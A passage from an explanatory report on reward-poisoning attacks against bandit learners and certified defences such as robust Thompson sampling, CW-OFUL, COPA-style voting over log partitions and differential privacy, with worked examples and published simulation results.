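The first two terms are the genuine average rewards of the two arms. The function β is the same uncertainty allowance as in the detection test of Wang, Wang and Wang. With two arms, a noise level of 0.1 and 100 records of each arm, the two allowances total about 0.11. Every other arm therefore looks worse than the target in the altered rewards.

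The attack exploits the fact that a learner with regret of order log T picks an arm that looks inferior only about log T times. The attacker has to alter rewards only on those picks, so the total change is also of order log T, while the learner chooses the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. In simulations with 100,000 rounds, the attack required a larger total change against UCB, which explores longer, than against epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling.

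A robust learner avoids this by trying arms that look worse more often than an efficient learner would. Xu and colleagues do this in their version of Thompson sampling for bandits without contexts. An attacker with budget C can lower an arm's total reward by at most C, so the learner adds C to every arm's total before averaging.

Suppose C = 100 and the best arm is really better than the target by 0.5. To make it look worse by 0.1, the attacker has to lower each of its rewards by 0.6. The learner's correction, divided by the arm's number of records, outweighs that 0.1 gap until the arm has about 1,000 records. By then, the attacker would have to lower the rewards by a total of about 600. It reaches its limit of 100 after about 170 picks, and the learner then starts receiving genuine rewards.

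The same correction lowers the learner's reward even when nobody attacks. The learner still tries an arm that really is worse by 0.1 about 1,000 times, and loses about 100 units of reward, the size of the budget. This happens for each inferior arm, so the regret bound contains C times the number of arms. When C is large, the learner's regret is not of order log T, so Liu and Shroff's theorem doesn't apply to it. The robust guarantee also stops applying if the attacker's budget is much larger than C.

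Liu and Shroff explain the contrast with earlier robust algorithms differently. In that earlier work, the attacker had to choose how to corrupt every arm's reward before learning which arm the learner would pick. The later guarantees show that this restriction isn't necessary if the learner plans for a large enough budget.

### Voting over separate parts of the log

Another way to limit an attacker is to ensure that each altered record can affect only one part of the system. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) do this in *COPA* for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored sequences of decisions. They split the log into disjoint parts, train a separate policy on each, and have the policies vote on each action.

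Altering K sequences can change at most K policies if each altered sequence stays in its part. Each changed policy can move one vote from the leading action to the runner-up, reducing the lead by two. If the lead is more than 2K votes, altering K sequences cannot change the action. This certificate applies to one situation at a time and holds for any training algorithm and any change to the data, including altered contexts and added records.

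For a contextual bandit, each sequence is a single record. Wu and colleagues assign records to parts using a hash, a number computed from the record's contents, so editing a reward can move the record from one part to another and affect two policies. An operator who expected attackers to alter only rewards could compute the hash from the visit's ID instead, so that each edit affects one policy.

The drawback is that each policy learns from only a small share of the data. In the earlier example, two articles had 10,000 showings each and click rates of 4% and 3%. If that log is split into 100 parts, each policy learns from 100 showings of each article, with about four clicks on the better one and three on the other. Roughly 65 policies would then vote for the better article and 35 for the other, a lead that certifies the choice against 14 altered records. The count from the full log was about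 100, but it covers only changes to rewards, not to other parts of a record.

On Yahoo's log of 8,000 visits, voting could not have ruled out the largest attack. To withstand 82 flipped rewards, the winning arm would need a lead of more than 164 votes. The log would therefore have to be split into at least 165 parts, each with about 48 visits and one or two clicks. Policies trained on so little data could hardly agree on the best of 20 articles.

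Wu and colleagues also pool votes over several recent time steps, because in a game the right action often stays the same for a while. Pooling strengthened the certificates considerably in their experiments on three reinforcement learning tasks. It might suit an app that treats the same patient every day, but not a news site whose successive visitors are different people. They also certify a lower limit on a policy's total reward, but for anyone in a rare situation this limit has the same weakness as a regret bound.

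### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a program's output. Its original purpose was to prevent anyone from inferring what a record contains. A learner satisfies it with parameter ε if changing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so changing k records multiplies that probability by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

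Differential privacy also limits poisoning. Suppose a private learner with ε = 0.1 would pick the target arm with probability 1% on the unaltered log. After ten records are altered, that probability is at most 2.7%. The limit reaches 100% at about 46 altered records, so it guarantees nothing from there on. Xu and colleagues similarly note that the guarantees of existing private bandits cover an arbitrary change to a single reward and don't carry over to an attacker who can change all of them.

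An operator can also choose the unit to protect. A hospital could protect each visit or everything one patient contributed. Protecting whole patients covers a patient who gives false reports throughout a trial, but it requires more noise.

That noise reduces accuracy even when the data is clean. To publish an article's click rate from 400 showings with ε = 0.1, a standard method adds random noise with an average size of 0.025. The click rate is only about 0.03, so the noise would hide most differences between articles. With 40,000 showings, the average noise would be 0.00025, which hardly matters. Each retraining on the same records weakens the guarantee, so a site that retrains every night would have to add more noise or accept a weaker limit.

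### What simulations have tested

Most published tests use attackers who interfere while the learner is running and try to cause as much regret as possible. In the contextual simulations of Xu and colleagues, with five arms, five dimensions, 5,000 rounds and an attack budget of 200, ordinary LinUCB and Thompson sampling almost never found the best arm. Their robust version of Thompson sampling and CW-OFUL nearly always did after a short period of exploration. CW-OFUL did slightly better when the learners knew the budget, and robust Thompson sampling did much better when they didn't. These results are a better guide than the theorems to performance at ordinary sizes. The proof for the version without contexts, for example, contains a constant above $10^{29}$.

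Zhang and Wang tested their learners on artificial data and on 6,497 real wines, each of which a simulated broker assigned to one of three agents. The attacker tried to make one agent look better by setting the other two agents' recorded profits to zero until the budget ran out. The robust learners lost less profit than the ordinary ones and made fewer unfair assignments.

Robustness can also increase regret when nobody attacks. In simulations without corruption, the algorithm that *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* proposes for unknown budgets had more regret than ordinary OFUL. With budgets of 180 or more, it beat the non-robust algorithms by a large margin and did only slightly worse than a version that knew the budget.

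No one appears to have published a test of any of these defences against the 2018 attack. The outcome is largely predictable for CW-OFUL and robust Thompson sampling, because an attacker who knows the weights can calculate a successful attack as before. Voting is harder to predict because the number of votes for an arm isn't linear in the rewards, so the attacker would have to decide which policies to change and then solve a separate problem for each. A test on Yahoo's log could measure how many flips this takes and how many genuine clicks the site would lose by splitting its data.
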